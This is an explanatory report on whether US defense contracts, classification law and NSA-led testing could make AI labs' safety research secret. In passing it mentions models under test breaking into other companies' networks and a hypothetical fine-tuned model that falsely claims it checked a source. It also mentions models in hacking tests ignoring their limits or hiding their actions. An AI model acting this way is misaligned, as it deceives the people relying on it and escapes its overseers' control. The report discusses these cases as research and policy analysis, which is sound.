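# Would defense work make AI safety research secret?

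## AI safety research, classification and the labs' defense work

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own errors and unwanted behavior or through misuse by people. Much of it is done by the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies publish some of their findings, which academics, governments and rival firms use. Since 2024, some of them have also supplied models to the US military and intelligence agencies, which keep a large share of their work secret. The best known of these defense-linked labs are OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The question is whether deeper defense work would make their safety research secret or restricted too.

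### The research

Alignment research is work on making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In 2022, for instance, OpenAI researchers asked people to rank a language model's answers from best to worst, then trained the model on the rankings. Raters preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times larger that had not been trained this way. Most readers of such work are other researchers, at universities and competing companies, who copy the method or look for flaws in it.

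Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that one pattern of activity inside the company's model, Claude, appeared whenever a text or picture had to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned the pattern up, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Interpretability research has a smaller and more technical audience.

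An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model a practice computer network and count how often it breaks in. Evaluation results reach the widest audience because companies print many of them in the report that accompanies a new model, which customers, journalists and officials read. Companies sometimes also disclose that a test went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

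The boundaries between areas of safety research are loose. Research on refusals, for example, is evaluation when it measures how often a model refuses a request and alignment work when it changes that rate. Refusals matter a good deal in the Pentagon's dealings with the labs.

### Classification in plain words

Classified information is information that the US government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. The law limits what may qualify. The three levels are Confidential, for information whose release officials expect to cause damage, Secret, if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret, if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

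A person needs a clearance to read classified information. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust that person with information up to a given level. The person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their current work requires the particular document. A cleared alignment researcher could read the files of her own project and discuss them with the other people on it, but she could not browse the Pentagon's files on AI failures.

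Separate computers enforce much of this. IBTimes UK, in *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, describes three Pentagon networks: NIPRNet, which is unclassified and connects to the internet; SIPRNet, for classified information; and JWICS, for top-secret material. SIPRNet and JWICS have no connection to outside networks. The Pentagon classifies cloud services by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers secret data, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and Level 7 is a semi-official label.

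US atomic energy law treats Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons and related information, as secret from its creation, or "born secret". Unlike other classified information, it is secret without an official having to decide so, and it stays secret until an official decides that it no longer is. AI research is not Restricted Data merely because it is sensitive, but a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might well contain some.

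Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, ranks below all of this. It is unclassified government information whose distribution is restricted by law, regulation or policy. Reading it requires a lawful government purpose but no clearance, and a contractor who holds it cannot post it online. The line between CUI and classified information is not entirely firm. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told reporters that details that look unclassified individually can reveal something classified when combined, according to IBTimes UK.

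### Four reasons a finding stays out of print

Suppose a lab's testers find a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards in four out of ten tries. The public may never hear of it, for reasons that people often confuse with one another.

The finding may be merely unpublished. The team moved on, or thought the result dull, and nobody ever forbade anyone to write it up.

The research may instead be commercially confidential. The company wants to keep it from competitors and attackers, and its employees have signed agreements not to disclose it. An employee who does so risks dismissal or a lawsuit, but the company can choose to release the research at any time.

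If the testers worked with a restricted Pentagon dataset and the result reveals part of it, the result may be controlled unclassified information (CUI). If it is, the company cannot release it without permission from the agency that controls the data.

Lastly, the testers may have found the weakness in a model running on a secret military system, and an official may have classified the finding. Only cleared people with a need to know can then read it, and only on approved computers. The person who found it is not allowed to take a copy home and could be prosecuted for publishing it.

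All four look the same from outside, since in each case no paper appears, but they differ in who can make the research public. One document can also fall under more than one of them. When the government released its AI contracts to The Intercept after a lawsuit, it blacked out some of the companies' tasks, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### The defense ties, 2024 to 2026

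Anthropic was the first of the labs to take on defense work. In 2024 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In June 2025 Anthropic announced a version of Claude exclusively for national security agencies, which only people who work in classified environments can use. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that this version had passed the same safety testing as every other Claude model, but customers without a clearance can't check that claim.

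On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced larger contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The announcement gave little detail, but The Intercept later obtained the contracts, which cover much more than software. The four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and to forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive test datasets built around military uses and briefings on missions and threats. Some of the briefings were to take place in classified settings. Performance results and risk forecasts are closely related to evaluation research, so even the first contracts provided for sharing safety-relevant findings with the military out of public view.

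In February 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told executives at a White House meeting that the military wanted AI models at every level of classification, The Decoder reported in *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters. Claude was then the only one of the companies' chatbots on classified networks, where it ran through third-party providers. The Pentagon also wanted the companies to drop their own usage restrictions and accept any lawful use. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the weapons partly on technical grounds. In a statement that Padmanabhan (2026) quotes in *OpenAI strikes deal with US Department of War*, the company said today's frontier models are not reliable enough for such weapons.

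The government responded within days. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran despite the ban.

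OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, with three stated limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its own safeguards, and that it would send cleared engineers to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." Their involvement is the most direct link so far between a lab's safety staff and classified work. The company did not say what the researchers do or whether they may write about it afterwards. The amended contract has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept. Two other documents in the same release indicated that the Pentagon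 had asked OpenAI to minimize its models' refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said that these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision.

Other firms followed on May 1, when the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling details. Vincent reported that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on August 31 on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal for its own staff.

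Anthropic had sued in two courts because the government had used two different statutes against it. It won on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which called the government's record "slim". It lost on September 25 in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both results can stand on the same facts because the statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the D.C. case covers "any person".

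The majority in the Washington ruling also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company has no access to the model after delivery. The judges cited occasions on which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The purpose of alignment research is to train models to behave in some ways and not in others. On the majority's reasoning, a lab's alignment choices can therefore be grounds for excluding it from defense contracts.

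On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) described a rehearing as likely. No decision had surfaced by early December 2026. Until one comes, the California injunction blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its contracts. It had set a September 30 deadline for ending all work that involves Anthropic. OpenAI's arrangement looks steadier. The company restated its three limits in July, and *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) still described them as current in late November.

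The national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, and three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, look after the science of the US nuclear arsenal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive claims that his company was the first to deploy frontier models at the national laboratories. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and Congress has given the department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry. CSIS adds that the classified weapons systems sit on closed networks, while much of the surrounding research does not. AI work at a nuclear laboratory can therefore be entirely open, Restricted Data, or somewhere in between. The government is still expanding these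 partnerships, and the Washington ruling does not govern them because it concerns Pentagon contracts.

### What would count as a shift

Defense work makes safety research secret only if a lab publishes less of it, or shows less of it to outside researchers, than it would with no defense customer. Secret military AI work exists, and some of it involves safety researchers, but that alone does not show that labs are sharing less than they otherwise would.

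Keeping the results of safety tests on Anthropic's national security models secret doesn't reduce the published literature, because neither the models nor the tests would have existed without the government as a customer. It does leave the public knowing less about a system in use. By contrast, if a lab would have published a general method for reading a model's internal activity but withholds it because the first trial took place on a classified system, outsiders lose research they would otherwise have had. A lab might also withhold the method to keep an edge over its rivals, in which case the Pentagon is not the cause.

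An alignment researcher with a security clearance may also spend a year on a classified deployment and publish nothing, even if no paper is suppressed. A list of withheld papers would not show this loss. Defense money could also increase published safety research, by funding work that the lab then publishes in full.

It also matters who restricts the research. An official may classify a result, or a contract may require the agency's approval before release. Government testers may withhold their findings, which has been a practical concern since Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency. A company may also withhold work without being asked, to avoid annoying a large customer. Some forecasters expect governments to lock the labs down completely, a much bigger change than any of these. Short of that, evidence of a shift would be a particular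 kind of alignment, interpretability or evaluation work that a defense-linked lab used to share, or would have shared, but that is now classified, treated as controlled unclassified information (CUI) or kept inside the company because of its defense work.

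## How law and defense contracts can restrict research

Several US laws and contract terms determine whether an AI lab may publish a safety finding. Which ones apply depends on who paid for the work, whose data went into it and what the researchers signed beforehand. A few rules apply to everyone in the country, but most apply to a lab only once it works for the government.

### Executive Order 13526

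Presidents, rather than Congress, write most of the rules on classified information. The current ones come from Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government.

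An official can classify information only under four conditions. The official must have written authority to classify it. The government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had someone produce it for the government. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

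The ownership test matters most to AI companies. Suppose a lab develops an interpretability method with its own money, on its own model, and shows it only to its own staff. The order gives officials no power to classify that method, even if it would be useful to a foreign military. If the Pentagon had paid for the same work, the lab would have produced it for the government, and officials could classify it. Control is harder to judge because the order doesn't define the word. When a lab gives the Pentagon a risk forecast, officials could presumably classify their own copy and any notes they add. That probably wouldn't give them control of the lab's original, though a cautious company might not want to take the risk.

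Two of the eight categories fit safety research well. One covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The other covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, which is close to what evaluators look for, such as prompts that make a military chatbot ignore its instructions.

The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, to spare an agency embarrassment or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security." A paper on why language models deceive their users would count as basic science on most readings. But an official who regards frontier models as strategic weapons might think that any technique for controlling them is clearly related to national security, and the order leaves that judgment to officials.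 They can also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new and damaging. For example, forty test scores that are harmless individually might together show which tasks a military system can't do.

A researcher whose work touches classified material can still, in principle, publish the unclassified parts. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and, where feasible, move a small classified portion into a separate addendum. A contractor who believes she has produced something that needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If officials can't name an earlier date for declassification, the standard term is ten years, and they can set it as high as 25. Even the standard term is longer than the nine years since the introduction of the transformer, the design behind today's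 language models.

Anyone with authorized access to the information can challenge its classification inside the agency, which must offer an impartial reviewer and protect the challenger from retribution. The challenger can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials. If the panel rules for the challenger, only the agency head can appeal, and only to the President. People outside the government can ask for a declassification review and appeal a refusal to the same panel. ISOO put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, more than half of which reached it because an agency had missed a deadline. Going to court is difficult because Obama's order creates no rights that a judge can enforce against the government. A lab could not rely on these routes to publish a finding while it still mattered.

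### Born secret

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the "born secret" category of Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information can fall into this category even if the government doesn't own it. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a weapon design on her own would therefore have Restricted Data, as would a lab with no defense contract whose tests of a commercial model produced such a design. Anyone may propose that the Department of Energy declassify something, but the department decides, and the appeals panel for ordinary classified information has no authority over the decision.

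Only one court has directly considered whether the government can use the Act to stop publication. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to run an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication until a full trial. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it could help a country build the weapon sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would take away some of the magazine's freedom.

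The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November. *United States v. Progressive* is a precedent for stopping a private author from publishing his own work, but a weak one, because it rests on one trial judge's ruling, made without a full trial, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning.

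### An AI version of Restricted Data

Some writers on AI policy have proposed giving AI research similar treatment. The fullest legal analysis is Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025). Alex Mark was at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the development of dangerous AI. They think such a scheme would be sound policy. They argue that if computer chips are the fissile material of the future, advances in algorithms are the nuclear science, and that a government that waits for a catastrophe before controlling those advances may not get a second chance.

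They also acknowledge that the scheme would face legal trouble. Agencies could not create it by themselves, because under current doctrine a power this large has to come from Congress. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, although courts may protect commercial research less. A law forbidding researchers to publish until an official approves would be a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication rather than a penalty afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government has to show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

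It would be hard to show that most alignment and interpretability research meets that test. Morland's article described a particular weapon whose effects everybody knew, whereas a paper on detecting deception in language models doesn't describe a weapon at all. Even a paper that makes models more capable usually does harm only if somebody else spends a lot of money building on it, and a judge might not consider that harm immediate. Mark and Scher concede that the scheme could depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI meets the standard. They could argue that the damage might be permanent, but irreparable harm is only one part of the test, and experts still disagree about how likely the damage is.

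The government would have its strongest case for restricting certain evaluation results. If an evaluator asks a model for help with a pathogen and gets correct, complete instructions, the record of that exchange could be dangerous as soon as it is published. A narrow statute covering such records might survive a court challenge. It would not affect most safety papers, but it would most restrict the evidence that outsiders need to judge how dangerous a model is.

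The question is harder for software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program, and a federal district court in California agreed that his code was protected speech. Mark and Scher point out that the case is not binding precedent and never reached the Supreme Court. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. If they are right, Congress could restrict the release of weights far more easily than the publication of papers. If it did, researchers outside the labs could still write about frontier models but might have few to study, since much interpretability research needs the weights.

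### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only through the patent system. The Patent Office shows certain applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order forbidding the inventor to disclose the invention. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor may ask for permission to disclose, petition to have the order lifted, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Anyone who violates the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

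Around 6,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years. The Patent Office counted 6,057 at the end of September 2022, most of them renewals. Cryptographers received such orders in the 1970s. Alignment researchers mostly have not, because they publish their methods or keep them private and seldom apply for patents. A lab that tried to patent a monitoring system for military AI would be more likely to receive one, but the order would cover only the invention in the application, not the lab's other research.

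### The policy that protects open research

The main federal policy favoring openness is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. If such research needs to be secret, the government is supposed to classify it. Agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research unless a statute requires them to. The aim was to stop officials from imposing partial secrecy on university scientists' unclassified work.

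The directive gives private AI labs only limited protection. It covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't apply to research that a company funds itself, though the government usually can't restrict that work without a contract, a clearance or a statute. Its definition of fundamental research also excludes proprietary research and product development, which make up much of what AI companies do. A lab could qualify if the Pentagon paid it to study, say, how models represent false statements, and both sides agreed at the start that the lab would publish the results. It would have a much weaker claim for tests of a product it was preparing for a military network. Because the directive is a presidential policy, a company would also have little legal basis for suing an agency that it thought had ignored it.

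### Approval clauses

Contracts can restrict research more than any of these rules, because a company can agree to limits that the government couldn't impose by law. The Pentagon's standard publication clause is 252.204-7000 in its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Contracting officers use the clause when a company will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release.

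Under the wording in use since 2016, the company may not release unclassified information about the contract, or about "any program related to this contract", without written approval from the contracting officer. It has to ask at least ten business days before the release and explain what it wants to release, where and why. It needs no approval if the information is already public, or if the project involves no controlled defense information and the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research. NSDD-189 therefore helps a contractor if the project's status as fundamental research was negotiated before the work began. The clause has no appeal procedure of its own.

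The clause may not bind the AI labs. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes Anthropic's July 2025 award as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement, and HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's June 2025 award as the same type. Congress created this kind of agreement to attract companies that dislike the usual procurement rules, so standard clauses apply only if the parties write them in. A lab might negotiate complete freedom to publish, or accept terms stricter than the standard ones. It could also face a similar requirement as a subcontractor, because companies that sign the clause must pass one on to their subcontractors. Claude reached classified networks through a system run by Palantir, a large defense contractor.

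If a contract involves classified information, the industrial security rules that bind all cleared contractors also require official review before the company tells the public anything about the contract, even unclassified information. The government gives the company a form that states which classification guidance it must follow.

### Guides, and who does the marking

A classification guide, approved by a senior official, lists which facts about a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. In 2010 the Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand guides in use. A guide for military chatbots might leave the model's name unclassified but classify its failure rate on targeting questions as Secret.

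The lab's own employees then apply the guide, a process called derivative classification. Under Obama's order, they don't need the authority to classify new information, but they must be trained every two years and carry the markings over from the guide or source document into whatever they write. If an engineer's summary of a test includes one line from a Secret briefing, that line is Secret in her summary too, and so is any paraphrase of it.

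Much would therefore depend on how broadly an official had written the guide, possibly years earlier and with no particular finding in mind. An entry covering "vulnerabilities of deployed AI systems" would include most of what a safety team discovers on a classified network. The order provides penalties for needless classification as well as for leaks. In practice, though, employees probably tend to mark too much, because that causes their company very little trouble, while marking too little could lose the company its contract.

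### What the labs' contracts reveal

The best evidence of what the labs have agreed to comes from more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit and reported on in September 2026. They show that all four companies could receive sensitive material, including the military test datasets and mission briefings described earlier. The Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement" of frontier models in fields such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. OpenAI's engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. All of this could bring government information into a lab's research.

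The Intercept doesn't describe any contract clause that allows the companies to publish what they learn or forbids them to. The contract passages that OpenAI released cover surveillance, weapons and the applicable law, but not publication. This doesn't prove that the labs are free to publish, because the government blacked out much of the record and had not yet handed over the classified-network agreements of companies other than OpenAI. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Senate committee that oversees the armed forces, complained that the Pentagon had announced its classified deployments with virtually no detail about the contract terms.

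Even the released pages are hard to rely on. In response to a request for final documents only, the government produced a version of OpenAI's contract containing the request for "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then within hours told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. If the government's own lawyer could be unsure which text was in force, outsiders are unlikely to learn soon whether that text includes an approval clause.

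A lab might also fear losing business if it published something embarrassing about a military system, even if its contract allowed publication. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Pentagon's Blacklisting of Anthropic Was ‘Unlawful Retaliation,’ Federal Court Finds* (2026), the judge in Anthropic's California case found that the Pentagon's designation of the company was "unlawful retaliation" for criticizing the Pentagon's AI plans. The same reasoning could protect a lab that published an unwelcome test result without breaking its contract. But Anthropic was arguing about policy, not publishing data, and its defeat in Washington left the Pentagon free to exclude it, so few companies will find the rulings encouraging.

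### What cleared employees sign

Some restrictions still apply to people after they leave a project. Everyone who receives a clearance signs a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information and to check with an official when unsure whether something is classified. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also promise to submit relevant writing for prepublication review, even after they move to a university or a rival lab. Reviewers are supposed to answer within 30 working days.

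The First Amendment offers these authors much less than it offered Morland. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Court let it take all of his earnings regardless, because he had broken his agreement. An author who disagrees with a reviewer can appeal within the agency and then sue, though judges tend to defer to the agency about what would cause damage. The appeals panel isn't available, since Obama's order excludes documents under prepublication review from its challenge procedure. (Whistleblower law opens a few other channels, mostly to officials and not to the public.)

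An alignment researcher who spends a year watching a model fail on a classified network will have hunches about where models fail in general. Both she and a reviewer may struggle to tell which hunches came from the classified work. Some researchers will probably decide it's simpler to write about something else.

### Restriction without classification

The government can also restrict information that isn't classified. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) must come from an agency or someone working on its behalf, so the marking doesn't apply to research a company has done for itself. But Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* warns that AI firms may receive CUI through proposals, technical support or contract paperwork, even when their product runs on someone else's computers. Customer data can also appear in an AI tool's prompts, outputs and logs, which safety researchers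 study. Someone who thinks a CUI marking is wrong can challenge it with the agency but must obey it in the meantime.

The Pentagon can restrict public access to information without classifying it. On July 30, 2026, its weapons-testing office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The reports describe how well major weapons work and where they fall short. They are now open only to holders of a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities.

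The explanation has some merit, since AI systems are good at combining scattered facts and Obama's order already allows officials to classify compilations. But if the Pentagon had used that power, an official would have had to find that particular compilations revealed something damaging, and a reader could have asked for a review. Instead, the Pentagon closed the whole series at once. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bloomberg (in a story carried by The Straits Times) that a 1983 law requires unclassified annual reports and a 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post them online. Officials also took the reports down after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but only briefly, and they kept giving paper copies to journalists.

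The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports yearly on the F-35 fighter. Earlier in 2026, defense officials had blocked the report by labeling it CUI. It was the first time in more than 20 years that the public had not received one.

Both episodes involved the government's own documents, so neither shows that the Pentagon could withdraw a company's paper. But they are relevant to evaluation research, because a report on how often a military AI system fails is essentially a weapons test report. The Pentagon's argument about combining facts would apply to it at least as well as to a report on tanks.

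### One finding, traced through the rules

Until recently, a lab could keep its models fairly separate from the government's secrets. A commercial model on a classified network processes secret documents when it answers questions, but its weights don't change. The Pentagon now plans secure facilities where AI companies would train versions of their models on classified data, according to Developments Today's *A Classified Training Environment for AI Models*, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Training would build the data into the weights, and nobody can reliably remove it. Employees might be unable to discuss the work with colleagues at their own company.

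Suppose such a project goes ahead, and a researcher with a security clearance tests a model that her lab has fine-tuned, or trained further, on secret intelligence reports. When she asks the model whether it has checked a source, it sometimes answers yes although it never opened the file. She then uses a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, and finds a pattern that appears when the model gives these false answers. What can she publish about this important result?

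She can't publish the intelligence reports, and she almost certainly can't publish the weights. The model might reproduce parts of the reports in response to the right prompt, so officials would have good reason to protect the weights at the same level as the reports. She also can't publish any transcripts that quote or paraphrase the reports.

The finding itself is less clear-cut. A military system that misleads its users plainly has a vulnerability, and she discovered this one while working for the government. If the classification guide covers such failures, she has to mark her report accordingly. If the guide doesn't mention them and she thinks the result may be sensitive, she protects it and sends it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. She could propose a vaguer sentence, such as "fine-tuning on specialized documents can increase false claims of verification."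 An official might approve that because it names no system and gives no numbers, but other researchers couldn't check it and might reasonably ignore it.

The researcher has the best chance of publishing her method, the probe. If the lab built it earlier, with its own money and on its own models, the government doesn't own it, and using it once on a secret system doesn't change that. The lab can describe the probe and demonstrate it on a public model, so long as the paper doesn't disclose the classified test. If she invented the probe during the project, the lab arguably produced it for the government. The paper would then need whatever approval the agreement requires, and officials could classify the technique if they thought disclosure would cause damage. She would argue that the probe is basic research, and she might well be right, but the people deciding would work for the government,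 which is the lab's customer. A rule proposed by the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, would weaken her position further. According to Mondaq, it could give the government broad ownership of customizations made under the contracts it covers.

Now suppose the commercial model, which has never processed a secret document, does the same thing. A colleague without a clearance notices it during routine testing, using public data and company computers. The government doesn't own this result and didn't ask for it, so officials can't classify it under the executive order. The lab can publish the transcripts, the failure rate and the probe, but it still can't reveal that the military version has the same fault.

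The colleague still needs to have found the behavior independently. If the cleared researcher told him where to look, even by saying only "try asking whether it opened the file," she may have disclosed classified information. Also, if the lab has signed an approval clause like the Pentagon's standard one, the contracting officer could argue that a flaw in the commercial model is information about a related program, because the military version is built on that model. The lab would reply that it found the flaw in its own product with its own money. The clause is broad enough to support either argument, and a company that hopes to renew the contract may decide to ask permission first.

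The order in which the lab tests its models therefore matters a lot. If it studies the commercial model thoroughly before any classified training begins, it owns the results and can publish them without asking anyone. If it first finds the behavior in the secret version, the people who know about it are the least able to tell their colleagues, and the lab has to wait for someone else to discover it.

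## Government testing of AI models behind classification

The federal government also tests commercial AI models, and a lab doesn't need a defense contract to take part. Until the spring of 2026, a small civilian agency did most of the testing that the public could see and published some of its results. Since June, officials have been building a classified test in which the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decisions, and the civilian agency has published very little. Evaluation has therefore moved further out of public view than any other part of safety research, although it's far from clear that the labs' own defense work is the reason.

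### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare models. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testers, but Commerce doesn't share control. The Homeland Security agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. That probably leaves the NSA with most of the technical expertise.

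The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a given model has reached it, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other officials. The order doesn't define the term or give a numerical threshold, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to lawmakers in July.

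A company can ask the government whether its next model qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to select those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because these partners get access first. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

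Testing may be less voluntary in practice. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the testing program, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Any company that saw this would probably hesitate to decline a voluntary test.

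Only one sentence in the order covers outsiders' access to the assessments. Agencies are to share them with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and officials decide what is appropriate. Agencies don't have to publish a summary, and a researcher who asks for results and gets nothing can't sue, because the order creates no enforceable rights. Under the ownership test in Obama's order, a lab can still publish its own hacking tests, but officials can classify scores from their own benchmark even when the model is an ordinary commercial product.

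The benchmark measures what a model can do to a computer system, not what it tends to do. Two models that can both break into a well-defended network could get the same score, even if one does so only when a tester tells it to and the other does so without being told because it has inferred that the answers to its assignment are stored there. Alignment researchers study this difference, and the order does not apply to that research.

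Classified testing could affect alignment research indirectly. A hacking test generates long transcripts of what the model tried, including any moment when it ignored its limits or hid what it was doing. If the tasks are classified, the transcripts presumably are too, so any alignment failure a tester noticed would also stay classified. A second presidential directive, signed on June 5, deals more directly with alignment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Meeting that requirement will take research, much of it on systems that the public can't examine.

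### The civilian testers stop publishing

The civilian agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which President Biden's administration set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. At the time, its instructions were to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

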